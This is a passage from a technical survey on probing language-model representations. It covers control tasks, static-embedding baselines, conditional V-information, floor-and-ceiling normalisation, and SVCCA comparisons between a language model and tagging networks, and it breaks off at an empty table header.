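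A contextual probe therefore has to beat the highest score a contextless probe can reach, which comes from guessing each word's most frequent label. This score can be high even for labels that describe a word's role in its sentence. *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) uses supertags, which specify how a word combines with the phrases around it (for example, that a verb takes an object on its right and a subject on its left). The corpus has 1,327 supertags, yet guessing the most frequent one for each word was right 71.6% of the time.

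### Choosing what text to run

Some properties belong to a word in general, such as how concrete or pleasant people find it. To get a contextual vector for the word, a researcher has to decide what text, if any, to put it in. Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026), in *Where meaning lives*, compared three options in ten transformers, five that use context on both sides of a word and five that use only the context to its left. They ran each word alone, in the fixed sentence "What is the meaning of the word [word]?", and in 50 sentences from the web, averaging the 50 vectors.

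They used these vectors to predict 58 features of English words, including human ratings, word frequencies and how quickly people recognise a word. The probe was a ridge regression, a linear method that penalises large weights. They scored it by $R^2$, the share of the variation in a feature that the probe accounts for, and subtracted the score of the same probe fitted to shuffled values.

Compared with running the word alone, adding context improved the prediction of every feature, with a median gain of 0.112. Averaging over real sentences consistently beat using the fixed template, but Tikhomirova and Wulff doubt that the difference justifies running 50 sentences per word. Context also affected where the features seemed to be. With words run alone, the scores peaked sharply at particular layers, whereas with either kind of context they stayed at 80–90% of their maximum through large parts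 of the network.

Running a word alone differs from using a contextless probe because, above the input layer, attention and feedforward blocks have processed the word, though without any neighbours. Context cannot add information about these features, since each word has only one value for each feature and a list of words and values would predict them perfectly. The gain of 0.112 must therefore come from making the features easier for a linear probe to read. One possible reason is that an average over 50 sentences also summarises the contexts a word appears in, which are informative about how pleasant or concrete it is.

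Context can add information when people have rated a word in a particular sentence. In *Learning to Look at the Other Side*, Feng, Ma and colleagues (2025) used two sets of such ratings, one for concreteness and one for how strongly a word evokes sight, hearing and nine other kinds of bodily experience. Concreteness predicted from BERT's vectors correlated with the actual ratings at 0.82 when the input was the whole sentence and 0.71 when it was only the word. For the bodily ratings, the correlations were 0.67 and 0.54. Each test set had only about 90 sentences, so the exact differences are uncertain, but the word alone clearly accounted for much of the predictive accuracy.

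### Untrained networks and random labels

Researchers can also test how much a probe can do by itself by giving it vectors that identify words but reflect no learning. A table of random word vectors provides such vectors for single words. Zhang and Bowman extended the idea to context by freezing all of an LSTM's weights at their random starting values. The LSTM's output at each word is an arbitrary but consistent mixture of that word and the words around it.

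Their best trained model combined a forward and a backward language model. With the probe trained on about 50,000 labelled sentences, the untrained network was only 3 percentage points behind this model on part of speech and 8 points behind on supertags. A trained forward-only model, which had no access to the words to the right, was 2 and 8 points behind, so the untrained network was nearly as good as that model on these tasks.

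With 1% of the labelled sentences, the best trained model lost 2 points on part of speech and 9 on supertags. The untrained network fell below every trained model, and below a baseline that guesses each word's most frequent label. Zhang and Bowman suspected that, given enough examples, the probe had recovered the neighbouring words from the untrained network's random mixture and memorised which combinations went with which tags. To test this, they trained probes to name a nearby word from a single vector, choosing among about 1,000 words. The probes did better with the untrained network's vectors than with any trained model's. They concluded that the trained models' advantage in tagging did not come from recording the neighbouring words better.

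Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, changed the labels instead of the vectors. Their control task assigns each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stays the same in every sentence. If "love" gets the adverb tag, every "love" counts as an adverb. No language model could have learned these tags from text, so a probe can succeed only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

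They tested probes on ELMo, a model with two bidirectional LSTM layers on top of a static embedding layer. The results for its first LSTM layer were:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, restricted to 10 dimensions | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

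The larger nonlinear probe gains 0.1 points on real tags and can memorise an arbitrary tag for almost every word. Dropout, which randomly disables units during training, was then the most popular way to constrain a probe, but it did not reliably improve selectivity. Shrinking the hidden layer did, with almost no loss of accuracy.

Selectivity also changed the comparison between layers. The linear probe correctly predicted 97.2% of real tags from ELMo's first layer, 96.6% from its second and 96.3% from an untrained LSTM that used ELMo's static embeddings. The second layer was therefore only slightly better than the untrained network on real tags, but accuracy on random tags differed more, at 71.2% for the first layer, 65.2% for the second and 75.7% for the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is harder to read from the second layer, so a probe there has to rely more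 on part of speech itself.

Pimentel and colleagues objected that a control task is a poor imitation of language because it removes all ambiguity. The ideal solution to the task is a lookup table that repeats the tag each word had in training and guesses the most common tag for new words. Choosing probes for high selectivity therefore means choosing ones that are bad at memorising, although memorising words is part of knowing a language.

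Hewitt and Liang also noticed that the nonlinear probe often mistook singular names ending in "s", such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", for plurals. They took this as a sign that an expressive probe may combine features in ways the model does not. Pimentel and colleagues replied that the nonlinear probe still made fewer errors overall, so it better showed what the vectors contain.

Their objections are stronger against using selectivity to choose probes than against using it as a warning. A control task shows that a probe could have memorised the words, but not how much of its accuracy on real tags came from memorisation.

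### Reading the neighbours

Control tasks concern the identity of the word itself, but Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, trained a probe to identify its neighbours. The probe had 64 hidden units and chose from a vocabulary of 8,282 words. Using BERT's vector for a word at the best layer, it named the next word 62.3% of the time and the previous word 51.2% of the time. It named words two positions away 24.2% of the time and words three positions away 14.7% of the time. With vectors from BERT's input layer, before any attention, its accuracy was between 6% and 12%.

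These are conservative estimates, since a probe that mistakes "walked" for "walks" counts as wrong but may know all it needs for tagging. Kunz and Kuhlmann proposed that every probing study should try to reject what they call the context-only hypothesis, which is that the probe uses nothing except the identities of the neighbouring words. They argued that none of the usual baselines can do this:

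- Random word vectors and control tasks test memorisation and contain no useful information about the context.
- Static embeddings lack the neighbours, so a contextual vector could beat them merely by including the neighbours.
- An untrained LSTM does include the neighbours, but a trained network may compress them in a more convenient form or keep a more useful selection of them.

The last argument is a reply to Zhang and Bowman, and it is only partly convincing. If recording the neighbouring words exactly were enough, the untrained network should have scored highest, since it recorded them best. A trained network that stores them in a more convenient form already helps the tagger. Kunz and Kuhlmann do establish that a high score is not evidence for any particular structure, such as a syntactic tree, because the words of a sentence largely determine its tree. They recommend treating probing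 results as a measure of how easily a probe can learn the task from a vector.

Results from Feng and colleagues illustrate the problem. They used a probe to decide whether the subject of a five-word sentence, always the second word, was a living thing. The probe was always right when given BERT's vector for the subject, and right 94% to 97% of the time when given the vector for any of the other four words. Accuracy fell to about 50% when the model read each of those four words alone, so the information had come from the context. In a small Llama model, which reads from left to right, accuracy was 55% for the word before the subject and at least 94% for the words after it. A word's vector can therefore carry information about other words, but the probe may have identified the subject from the vector and learned in its own training which nouns name living things.

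Restricting the probe is an unreliable remedy. Kunz and Kuhlmann trained probes to label the grammatical relation between two words. With up to 1,024 training examples, probes did better on BERT's input layer than on its sixth layer. The sixth layer gave better results only with more examples. This is probably because a probe first learns easy cases, such as that "the" is a determiner, and these are easiest to learn where word identity is clearest. Small training sets had favoured the trained model in Zhang and Bowman's study because it was compared with an untrained network. They had the opposite effect when the comparison was with the learned static embeddings of BERT's input layer.

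Even the number of entries in a vector affected the results. ELMo's static vectors have half as many entries as those from its first LSTM layer. When each static vector was repeated to match that length, which adds no information, the static layer outperformed the LSTM layer with up to 2,048 training examples. With all the training examples, the repetition made no real difference, and the LSTM layer scored 86% to the static layer's 73%.

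### Subtracting the word

The most direct comparison fits one probe to the contextual vector and another to a static embedding, and subtracts one score from the other. In 2020 Pimentel and colleagues did this for multilingual BERT in eleven languages, choosing the best of 50 nonlinear probes each time. Their static embeddings came from fastText, which builds a word's vector partly from the letter sequences inside it. These were the gains from BERT, in bits, for five of the languages:

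| Language | Part of speech | Grammatical relation |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| Korean | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| Czech | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| Finnish | −0.06 | 0.10 |
| Turkish | −0.13 | 0.05 |

BERT beat fastText on part of speech in only five of the eleven languages. On grammatical relations, which depend more on context, it did better than fastText in all eleven, but even the largest gain, in English, was only about 12% of the total uncertainty. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that part of speech is a poor test of contextual vectors, because most words are hardly ambiguous. BERT is an early model, so these figures are mainly of historical interest, but the negative gains suggest a problem with the method.

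In theory a gain cannot be negative. Let $B$ be the static embedding, $R$ the contextual vector and $Y$ the property. If $R$ identifies the word, then $B$ is a function of $R$, and anyone who knows $R$ learns nothing new from $B$. The ordinary conditional entropies are then related by

$$H(Y \mid R) = H(Y \mid B, R) \le H(Y \mid B)$$

so the difference $H(Y \mid B) - H(Y \mid R)$ is at least zero. It equals the conditional mutual information $I(Y; R \mid B)$, which is what the context adds for a reader that already knows the word. Real probes have limited forms and limited data, and may fail to recover the word from $R$. In that case subtraction penalises the contextual vector for making the word harder to identify, even if it has added something about the context.

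### Conditional probing

Hewitt and colleagues solved this problem by giving the static embedding to both probes. One probe receives $B$ with a row of zeros in place of the contextual vector, and the other receives $B$ and $R$ side by side. The difference between their losses estimates the conditional V-information, the amount that $R$ adds for a chosen family of probes:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to Y \mid B) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B, R)$$

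The plain comparison is a difference between two separate amounts of V-information. The starting uncertainty $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y)$ appears in both and cancels:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to Y) - I_{\mathcal{V}}(B \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid R)$$

Subtracting the plain result from the conditional one leaves

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid R) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B, R)$$

which is how much the static embedding helps a probe that already has the contextual vector. With ideally fitted probes this is never negative, because a probe can always ignore the extra input. The plain comparison therefore never credits the context with more than the conditional one does, and it credits it with less whenever the layer has lost something that the embedding still provides.

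Suppose, for example, that a property has two equally common values, so that its entropy is 1 bit. The best linear probe leaves 0.88 bits of uncertainty with the static embedding, 0.95 with a deep layer's vector and 0.15 with both. The two comparisons give:

$$\text{plain: } 0.88 - 0.95 = -0.07 \text{ bits} \qquad \text{conditional: } 0.88 - 0.15 = 0.73 \text{ bits}$$

The deep layer does slightly worse than the word alone in the plain comparison, but in the conditional comparison it removes most of the uncertainty that the word leaves. Two weak inputs can combine this well even in a linear probe. For example, the embedding might contain the property's value added to a much larger unrelated number, while the deep layer contains mainly that unrelated number. A probe that has both can subtract the second from the first to recover the value. The deep layer thus contributes 0.73 bits alongside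 the embedding, but a probe given only that layer could extract just 0.05 bits.

The result still depends on the family of probes. Suppose that, in the invented language of plain and reversed words, a contextual vector supplied only the context bit. It would add no information for linear probes, but it would add the full bit for a suitable nonlinear probe.

Hewitt and colleagues used linear probes on ELMo and RoBERTa. For ELMo's two LSTM layers, the information beyond the static layer was, in bits:

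| Property | Plain, layer 1 | Plain, layer 2 | Conditional, layer 1 | Conditional, layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 17 tags | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Part of speech, detailed English tags | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Grammatical relation | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Named entities | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

In the plain comparison, the second layer has a fifth less information about part of speech than the first. Conditioning halves that gap for the 17 tags and reduces it to 0.01 bits for the detailed ones. Most of the information the second layer seemed to have lost is provided by the word itself, which supports what Hewitt and Liang suggested two years earlier. However, differences of 0.01 bits mean little because the probes are not ideally fitted. If they were, the conditional figure for sentiment on layer 1 could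 not be below the plain one, as it is here.

The results for RoBERTa's twelve layers were similar. Information about part of speech appeared to decline in the later layers by the plain comparison, but the information that the static layer could not supply persisted much deeper. Conditioning also reduced the differences between layers for grammatical relations, but it did not change the results for named entities or sentiment.

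### Places, dates, pain and emotions

Researchers have since used probes to claim much more than that a model represents part of speech, often without comparing their results with those from static embeddings. Barenholtz's *World Properties without World Models* (2026) made that comparison for four published cases. Two came from Gurnee and Tegmark's *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2024), which used linear probes to predict the coordinates of places and the dates of historical figures from Llama-2's vectors for their names. Gurnee and Tegmark described these representations of space and time as basic ingredients of a world model.

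Barenholtz took their 39,585 places and 37,539 historical figures and replaced the language model with static embeddings from GloVe, Word2Vec and fastText. These methods give each word a vector based on the words that occur near it in a large corpus. The vector for a name was the average of its words' vectors, and the probe was again a ridge regression. For comparison, Barenholtz also ran Llama-2-7B and a smaller open model, Pythia-2.8B. On the same test items, the values of $R^2$ were:

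| Source of the vector | Latitude | Longitude | Year of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Word2Vec | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| Llama-2-7B, static embeddings averaged over the name | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Pythia-2.8B, selected layer | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Llama-2-7B, selected layer | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| The true country or century and nothing else | 0.96 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

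Averaged word vectors thus accounted for about half of the variation, without processing the name in context. Barenholtz looked for words that could carry this information. Names of eastern places were closer to British spellings such as "organising", names of western places to American universities, and names of southern places to words such as "dengue".

The language models did considerably better than the static vectors. Adding the static vectors to the models' own raised $R^2$ by at most 0.01, so conditioning on the static vectors, instead of comparing the two scores directly, would have changed the difference very little.

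Most of the advantage came from assigning places to the right country and people to the right century. The last row of the table shows that this alone would give an almost perfect score. Within a country, the correlation between predicted and true latitude was 0.35 for Llama-2-7B and 0.06 for GloVe. Within a century, the probe could not put people in a meaningful order with any of the vectors. When Barenholtz left a whole continent out of the training data, the probe predicted its coordinates worse than a constant guess with every kind of vector. When whole periods were left out, the language models kept a small advantage, with $R^2$ of 0.11 for Pythia and 0.19 for Llama-2, while GloVe and Word2Vec were below zero.

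Averaged word vectors do not distinguish between places or people with the same name, such as two cities called Paris or two men called John Smith. Barenholtz therefore also used Wikipedia2Vec, which has a separate static vector for each Wikipedia article. On the items that had such a vector, $R^2$ was 0.79 for both coordinates, compared with 0.77 and 0.81 for Pythia and 0.89 and 0.90 for Llama-2. For year of death it was 0.80, compared with 0.74 for Pythia and 0.82 for Llama-2. By this measure, the article vectors do about as well as Pythia on places and Llama-2 on dates.

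Pythia and Llama-2 predicted the locations of places noticeably more accurately than the article vectors did, despite the similar values of $R^2$. The median error was 1,192 km for Pythia, 758 km for Llama-2 and 2,448 km for the article vectors.

The third case was *The Pain Axis* (2026), in which Tagliabue, Dung and Berg found a direction in the vectors of 25 open language models that separates sentences about pain from sentences about fear, sadness and other controls. Barenholtz repeated the analysis on the same sentences with averaged static word vectors. Performance was measured by AUC, the probability that a random pain sentence scores higher than a random control (0.5 is chance). On the main set of 200 sentences, static vectors reached 0.85–0.88 and the language models 0.91–1.00, while counting keywords had given 0.73. Static vectors also scored injuries described as painless well below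 the pain sentences. But they separated pain only weakly from intense pleasant experiences (AUC 0.66–0.71), whereas all 25 language models were reported to separate the two.

Sofroniew and colleagues showed in 2026 that the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 predict what a character in a story feels, even when the story was written under instructions never to name the emotion. Those stories are not public, so Barenholtz used 709 stories that another model had written from the same instructions for an independent replication. Averaged word vectors identified the right emotion out of twelve 41–51% of the time, compared with about 8% for guessing. Even the static vector for the emotion's name, used without any training stories, gave 28–33%. Stories that avoid naming an emotion evidently still contain many of the words that usually accompany its name. In a separate collection of Reddit comments,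 removing every comment that contained an emotion word lowered the AUC by only about 0.01.

Barenholtz does not conclude that language models lack internal models of the world, or that they lack emotions or pain. The claim is that accurate decoding, even on new items, cannot distinguish such a model from associations between words. Several limits apply to the comparison as well:

- Llama-2-7B was the largest language model tested on places and dates, and larger ones may have more than a coarse sorting by country.
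- Wikipedia2Vec receives the identity of each place or person, which a language model must infer from the name. It also learned from Wikipedia, the source of the datasets.
- Averaging discards word order, so the static results are a lower bound on what word associations can support.
- The emotion result comes from different stories and has no language model's score on the same stories beside it.
- Static vectors cannot address experiments that change a model's activations and observe its behaviour, which both the pain and the emotion studies included.

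The comparison most weakens arguments that rest only on a probe's accuracy. It doesn't explain the models' sharper maps or their separation of pain from excitement, which might reflect richer word associations or something else.

### Floors and ceilings

A static embedding is only one possible baseline, and a score well above it may still be far from what the text allows. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, posted in October, proposed placing every probe score between a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the best prediction from a declared set of simple inputs, such as the word alone. The ceiling is the best prediction from everything the model received. The normalised score is the share of the distance between them that the probe covers:

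$$U = \frac{R^2_{\text{probe}} - R^2_{\text{floor}}}{R^2_{\text{ceiling}} - R^2_{\text{floor}}}$$

For labels, accuracy can replace $R^2$. Suppose that guessing each word's most frequent tag gives 90% accuracy and that the best possible tagger, given the whole sentence, reaches 98%. A probe with 97% accuracy gains seven of the eight possible percentage points over guessing, so $U$ is 0.875.

The ceiling matters when researchers compare results from different data. Garg trained small transformers to estimate an effect from the noisy results of several scientific studies, and probed them for the total weight that the studies deserve. On noisier data, the probe's $R^2$ fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the exact ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The probe recovered 82% of the available range, up from 78%, so its lower $R^2$ doesn't show that the model's vectors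 had become worse. Conditional probing would not have revealed this, because the conditional gain also fell by about half. Comparisons between languages need the same caution, because languages differ in how ambiguous their words are.

Garg also calculated floors for several published probes. For the user's age, gender, education and social status, a classifier given only short sequences from the conversation was 92–98% accurate. The published probes on Llama-2's chat model reached 94–98%, so they add little to what can be predicted from the text. Linear probes for black and white discs in the Othello model were about 75% accurate, below the 80% floor based on who had placed each disc. Probes for the truth of a statement exceeded their floor by more. When Garg trained the floor on comparisons of numbers and tested it on translations from Spanish, it was at chance, while the published probes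 were 97% accurate.

A baseline that used only the sequences of two to four letters in each name reached an $R^2$ of 0.61 on Gurnee and Tegmark's world places. That is slightly higher than the 0.50–0.59 Barenholtz obtained from averaged word vectors, presumably because spelling reflects the local language. For places in New York City, the letter sequences reached 0.33, while the published probes reached 0.22 with the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 and 0.36 with the 70-billion-parameter version.

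The floor therefore depends on which simple inputs a researcher tries, and a floor that is too low makes the model look better than it is. Garg recommends choosing the inputs before looking at the probe's scores and, where there is no obvious choice, reporting a series of floors from increasingly rich inputs. Ceilings are harder to estimate for real text. In most of the language-model cases, Garg set the ceiling to 1, which can understate but not overstate the share that a probe recovers.

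## Comparing a module with its counterpart in a tagging model

A probe may miss a property because it is the wrong kind of probe, or succeed largely by learning the task itself. Saphra and Lopez try to avoid both problems by comparing the language model with a tagger, a second network they train with the same kinds of module to predict linguistic labels instead of words. They run both networks over the same text and measure how similar the vectors are between the two embedding layers and between the matching recurrent layers. They reason that if a layer of the language model encodes part of speech, it must resemble the matching layer of a network trained to predict part of speech.

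With primes for the tagger's own modules and $y$ for the tags, the tagger is:

$$h^{e\prime}_t = \text{embedding}'(x_t)$$

$$h^{1\prime}_t,\ c^{1\prime}_t = \text{LSTM}'(h^{e\prime}_t,\ h^{1\prime}_{t-1},\ c^{1\prime}_{t-1})$$

$$\hat{y}_{t+1} \sim \text{softmax}'(h^{1\prime}_t)$$

Like the language model, the tagger predicts something about the next word. After "these cats live", the language model might predict the word "in", while the tagger predicts a preposition. Saphra and Lopez also trained input taggers, which label the word just read (here "live", a verb), because that is what most probes do.

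In the invented language of plain and reversed words, the tag depends on the bit that distinguishes the two kinds of word, so an input tagger would have to store that bit in its embeddings. If the language model's embeddings stored the same bit, the two layers would match perfectly. Comparing them would therefore reveal the shared bit, even though no contextless probe could get the tag from either layer.

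### How SVCCA works

The units of two separately trained networks don't correspond. The fifth number in one network's vector has no particular relation to the fifth in the other's, and the vectors may differ in length. Singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA), which Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) introduced in *SVCCA*, handles this in four steps by finding combinations of units that behave alike over a whole dataset.

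1. **Collect paired activations.** Run both networks over the same $N$ tokens. Put one layer's vectors in the rows of a matrix $A$ and the other layer's in the rows of $B$, so that row $t$ of each belongs to the same token, and subtract the mean from every column.
2. **Reduce each matrix.** Singular value decomposition rewrites a matrix in terms of uncorrelated directions, ordered by how much the data vary along them. Keep the first directions that together account for 99% of the variance, and call the results $A'$ and $B'$.
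3. **Align them.** Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the weighted sum of the columns of $A'$ and the weighted sum of the columns of $B'$ that correlate most strongly. It then finds the next best pair, uncorrelated with the first, and so on.
4. **Average the correlations.**

In symbols, with $w_i$ and $v_i$ for the weights of the $i$-th pair:

$$\rho_i = \max_{w_i,\,v_i}\ \text{corr}(A'w_i,\ B'v_i) \quad \text{with } A'w_i \perp A'w_j \text{ and } B'v_i \perp B'v_j \text{ for all } j < i$$

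$$\bar\rho = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\rho_i$$

Raghu and colleagues average over as many pairs as the smaller layer allows, while Saphra and Lopez treat the number of pairs as a setting to choose.

Here is an example with four contexts and two units in each layer:

| Last word read | Next word | Language model, unit 1 | Language model, unit 2 | Tagger, unit 1 | Tagger, unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
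| the | noun | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| this | noun | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| they | verb | 0 | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| we | verb | −2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |

Every unit of the language model has a correlation of 0.5 with every unit of the tagger, so comparing single units would suggest a vague resemblance. The sum of the two units is $(2, 2, -2, -2)$ in both networks, so $\rho_1 = 1$. This shared direction separates the contexts before nouns from those before verbs. The difference between the units is $(2, -2, 2, -2)$ in the language model and $(2, -2, -2, 2)$ in the tagger. These differences are uncorrelated, so $\rho_2 = 0$ and the SVCCA score is 0.5.

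If the language model also had a third, very faint unit with the values $(0.1, -0.1, -0.1, 0.1)$, that unit would account for only 0.25% of the layer's variance, so step 2 would drop it and the score would stay at 0.5. Without step 2, the score would rise to 1, because CCA is unaffected by scale and the faint unit matches the tagger's second direction exactly. Raghu and colleagues included this step because they found that low-variance directions are mostly noise. It is a reasonable default, but it could also discard a rare linguistic property that the layer encodes faintly.

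The jump to 1 also happens because three independent directions can reproduce any list of four numbers with a mean of zero. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) proved a general version of this in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. If multiplying a layer's vectors by an invertible matrix leaves a score unchanged, the score cannot distinguish between layers with at least as many independent directions as data points. CCA therefore needs many more tokens than units.

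### The experiment

Saphra and Lopez trained their two-layer LSTM for 50 passes over 227 million tokens of English Wikipedia and saved it after each pass. They trained taggers for five sets of labels. Two are part-of-speech sets, one coarse and automatically produced, the other finer and annotated by people. Two are sets of semantic tags, which make distinctions that part of speech does not, such as whether a comma marks a conjunction, a disjunction or an apposition. The last is topic, where the label of every word is the Wikipedia article it comes from. As a control they trained each tagger again on randomly shuffled labels. The accuracies were:

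| Labels | Number of labels | Next word's label | Current word's label | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, coarse | 17 | 50% | 93% | 21% |
| Part of speech, fine | 36 | 51% | 95% | 14% |
| Semantic, coarse | 14 | 55% | 91% | 22% |
| Semantic, fine | 67 | 50% | 88% | 17% |
| Topic | 100 | 36% | 37% | 5% |

For the comparison, the language model and all the taggers processed the same 191,000 tokens from 100 articles. This text needs no labels, since only the taggers' training uses them. The method is also faster than probing, because one trained tagger can be compared with all 50 saved versions of the language model, whereas probing requires new probes for each version. The similarity experiments took hours, while the probing experiments took days.

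In theory the scores run from 0 to 1. To find the practical maximum, Saphra and Lopez compared the language model with a second one that differed only in its random starting values. The similarity rose to about 0.64 during training, and they did not expect any tagger to score higher. Each layer also resembled the same layer of the second model more than it resembled other layers of its own model, which supports comparing each layer with its counterpart.

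### Changes during training

The embedding layers of the language model and the taggers were all highly similar, but became less so as training went on. Saphra and Lopez suggest that every task first benefits from the same easily learned properties of words, which the language model then gradually replaces with more specialised ones.

In the recurrent layers, the language model was most similar to the coarse part-of-speech tagger. Its similarity to both semantic taggers was consistently lower, and its similarity to the topic tagger was lowest and took longest to stabilise. In the first recurrent layer, similarity to every tagger fell at first and then rose. Saphra and Lopez conclude that the model learns part of speech early, because part of speech depends mostly on nearby words, and keeps learning about topic, which depends on vocabulary spread over a long stretch of text.

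The order of the label sets is less certain than the difference between part of speech and topic. The coarse part-of-speech tagger was trained on Wikipedia articles that were also in the language model's training data, while the fine part-of-speech and semantic taggers were trained on a different corpus. Saphra and Lopez acknowledge that this overlap may have raised the coarse tagger's score. When they ran the comparison on text from the other corpus, similarities for the taggers trained on that corpus were generally higher, but not by enough to change their analysis. When they used input taggers, however, similarity to the coarse part-of-speech tagger dropped sharply, and the fine part-of-speech tagger became the most similar. A difference in corpus cannot explain the low score for topic, because the topic tagger was trained on the same articles as the coarse part-of-speech tagger.

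For comparison, Saphra and Lopez ran diagnostic classifiers on the same saved models. The classifiers' scores hardly changed over the language model's training, even though the model's predictions improved and its vectors changed considerably. This was true whether the classifiers predicted the current word's label or the next word's. Saphra and Lopez concluded that diagnostic classifiers are ineffective for studying how a model learns.

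This conclusion goes further than the evidence. The first measurement came after a full pass through 227 million tokens, when part of speech may already have been as easy to decode as it would ever be. A flat line would then be accurate, even if the model went on to improve at other things, such as choosing between nouns. SVCCA compares entire layers, so it responds to any change in how they are organised, including changes unrelated to the labels. Its greater sensitivity helps to detect that a layer has changed, but doesn't show which property the change involves.

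### From similarity to encoding

The main difficulty is that the similarity score is an average over all the directions in a layer, while the question is about one property. According to *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024), several popular measures amount to fitting linear decoders on both sets of vectors and averaging how well their outputs agree over a great many arbitrary targets, of which part of speech would be only one.

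A tagger's layer contains much besides tags, because it has to process the words it reads. A tagger trained on shuffled labels cannot learn anything about part of speech, yet its similarity to the language model was well above zero, probably because both networks process the same text. We should therefore measure how much more similar the real tagger is to the language model than the shuffled one is. In the terms Garg later used for probes, the shuffled tagger provides a floor and the second language model a ceiling.

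For topic, the real tagger was consistently below the floor. Saphra and Lopez infer that early in training the language model has removed the context needed to identify the topic. But averaging could produce the same result in a model that encodes topic perfectly. Suppose, for example, that each layer has 200 directions. The language model shares ten with the topic tagger exactly, and those ten determine the topic, but the other 190 have correlations of only 0.1 because the topic tagger has specialised in long-range vocabulary. The score is

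$$\bar\rho = \frac{10 \times 1 + 190 \times 0.1}{200} = 0.145$$

A shuffled tagger, which isn't trained to specialise, might have a correlation of 0.2 in every direction and so score 0.2. The language model would then be more similar to the network that has learned nothing about topic. A score below the control shows that the two networks organise their vectors differently, but it doesn't show that the information is missing.

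The same caution applies to the falling similarity of the embedding layers. If the language model's embeddings stopped sharing a few directions with the tagging model's, such as ones related to word frequency, the score would fall even if they kept all their information about part of speech. Frequent words also dominate this comparison, because each word counts once for every occurrence. The 191,000 tokens contain at most about 20,000 different pairs of static embeddings, one for each word in the vocabulary.

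Two networks can also encode the same property in forms that CCA cannot match. Take the nouns whose gender is the product of two numbers, $a$ and $b$, in the language model's embedding. A gender tagger might store the same two numbers, and the score would then be 1 even though a linear probe cannot predict gender from them. But the tagger might instead store the gender itself, $ab$. No weighted sum of $a$ and $b$ correlates with $ab$, so the score would be 0, although the language model's embeddings determine every noun's gender. Using the same type of module makes a shared form more likely but doesn't guarantee it. Saphra accepts that no theory requires similar modules to have similar vectors, and relies on the observation that they usually do. The thesis cites a 2020 comparison by Wu and colleagues, in which models of the same family were more similar than models of different families.

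Defining similarity purely by information would avoid this problem but make the comparison trivial. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* defines two vectors as similar if neither contains any information about the input that the other lacks. Any two embedding tables that give each word its own row meet this condition, since both identify the word. SVCCA adds a comparison of how the vectors encode information, and its results are best understood that way.

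The tagger has one recurrent layer and the language model has two, so it is unclear which layers correspond. Saphra and Lopez used one layer in the tagger because, with limited labelled data, it predicted topics more accurately than two. That layer receives embeddings, like the language model's first recurrent layer, but passes its output to a softmax, like the second. Because it corresponds partly to each, a difference between the language model's two layers could reflect either their content or how closely their positions match that of the tagger's layer.

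Similarity does not show that the language model uses what it shares with the tagger. Raghu and colleagues came closer to testing this kind of use in image classifiers. They trained two classifiers from different starting values and found the directions that a 512-unit layer of one shared most strongly with the same layer of the other. When they restricted the layer to the top 25 of these directions, the classifier was nearly as accurate as with all 512. A similar experiment here would restrict a language model's layer to the directions it shares with a tagger and check which predictions the model still makes. Model stitching, which feeds one network's vectors into another network's next module, also goes beyond correlation.

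### Do the scores track function?

SVCCA did badly in an early test on image classifiers. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten networks that differed only in their starting values. They took each layer of one network and checked whether the most similar layer in another was the one in the same position. Two versions of SVCCA picked the right layer 9.9% and 15.1% of the time. Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), which they proposed as a replacement, was right 99.3% of the time. For centred matrices $A$ and $B$, it is

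$$\text{CKA}(A, B) = \frac{\lVert B^{\top}A \rVert_F^2}{\lVert A^{\top}A \rVert_F\ \lVert B^{\top}B \rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. In effect, it checks whether tokens that are close together in one layer are also close together in the other, and it gives most weight to the directions with the largest variance.

SVCCA did much better on text than on images. On transformer encoders trained to translate from English to German, it found the right layer 76–91% of the time, depending on the version of SVCCA and on where in the layer Kornblith and colleagues took the vectors. Linear CKA found the right layer 74–96% of the time. SVCCA's failure on images is therefore weak evidence against using it on language models.

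Matching layers is still not the same as tracking what a network can do. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, built collections of BERT models and measured whether pairs with more dissimilar vectors also differed more in function. They tested a weighted variant of CCA (PWCCA), linear CKA and the Procrustes distance, which is the distance that remains after rotating one set of vectors to fit the other as closely as possible. These are some of the rank correlations between dissimilarity and functional difference, where 1 would be perfect agreement:

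| What varied between models | Functional difference | PWCCA | CKA | Procrustes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
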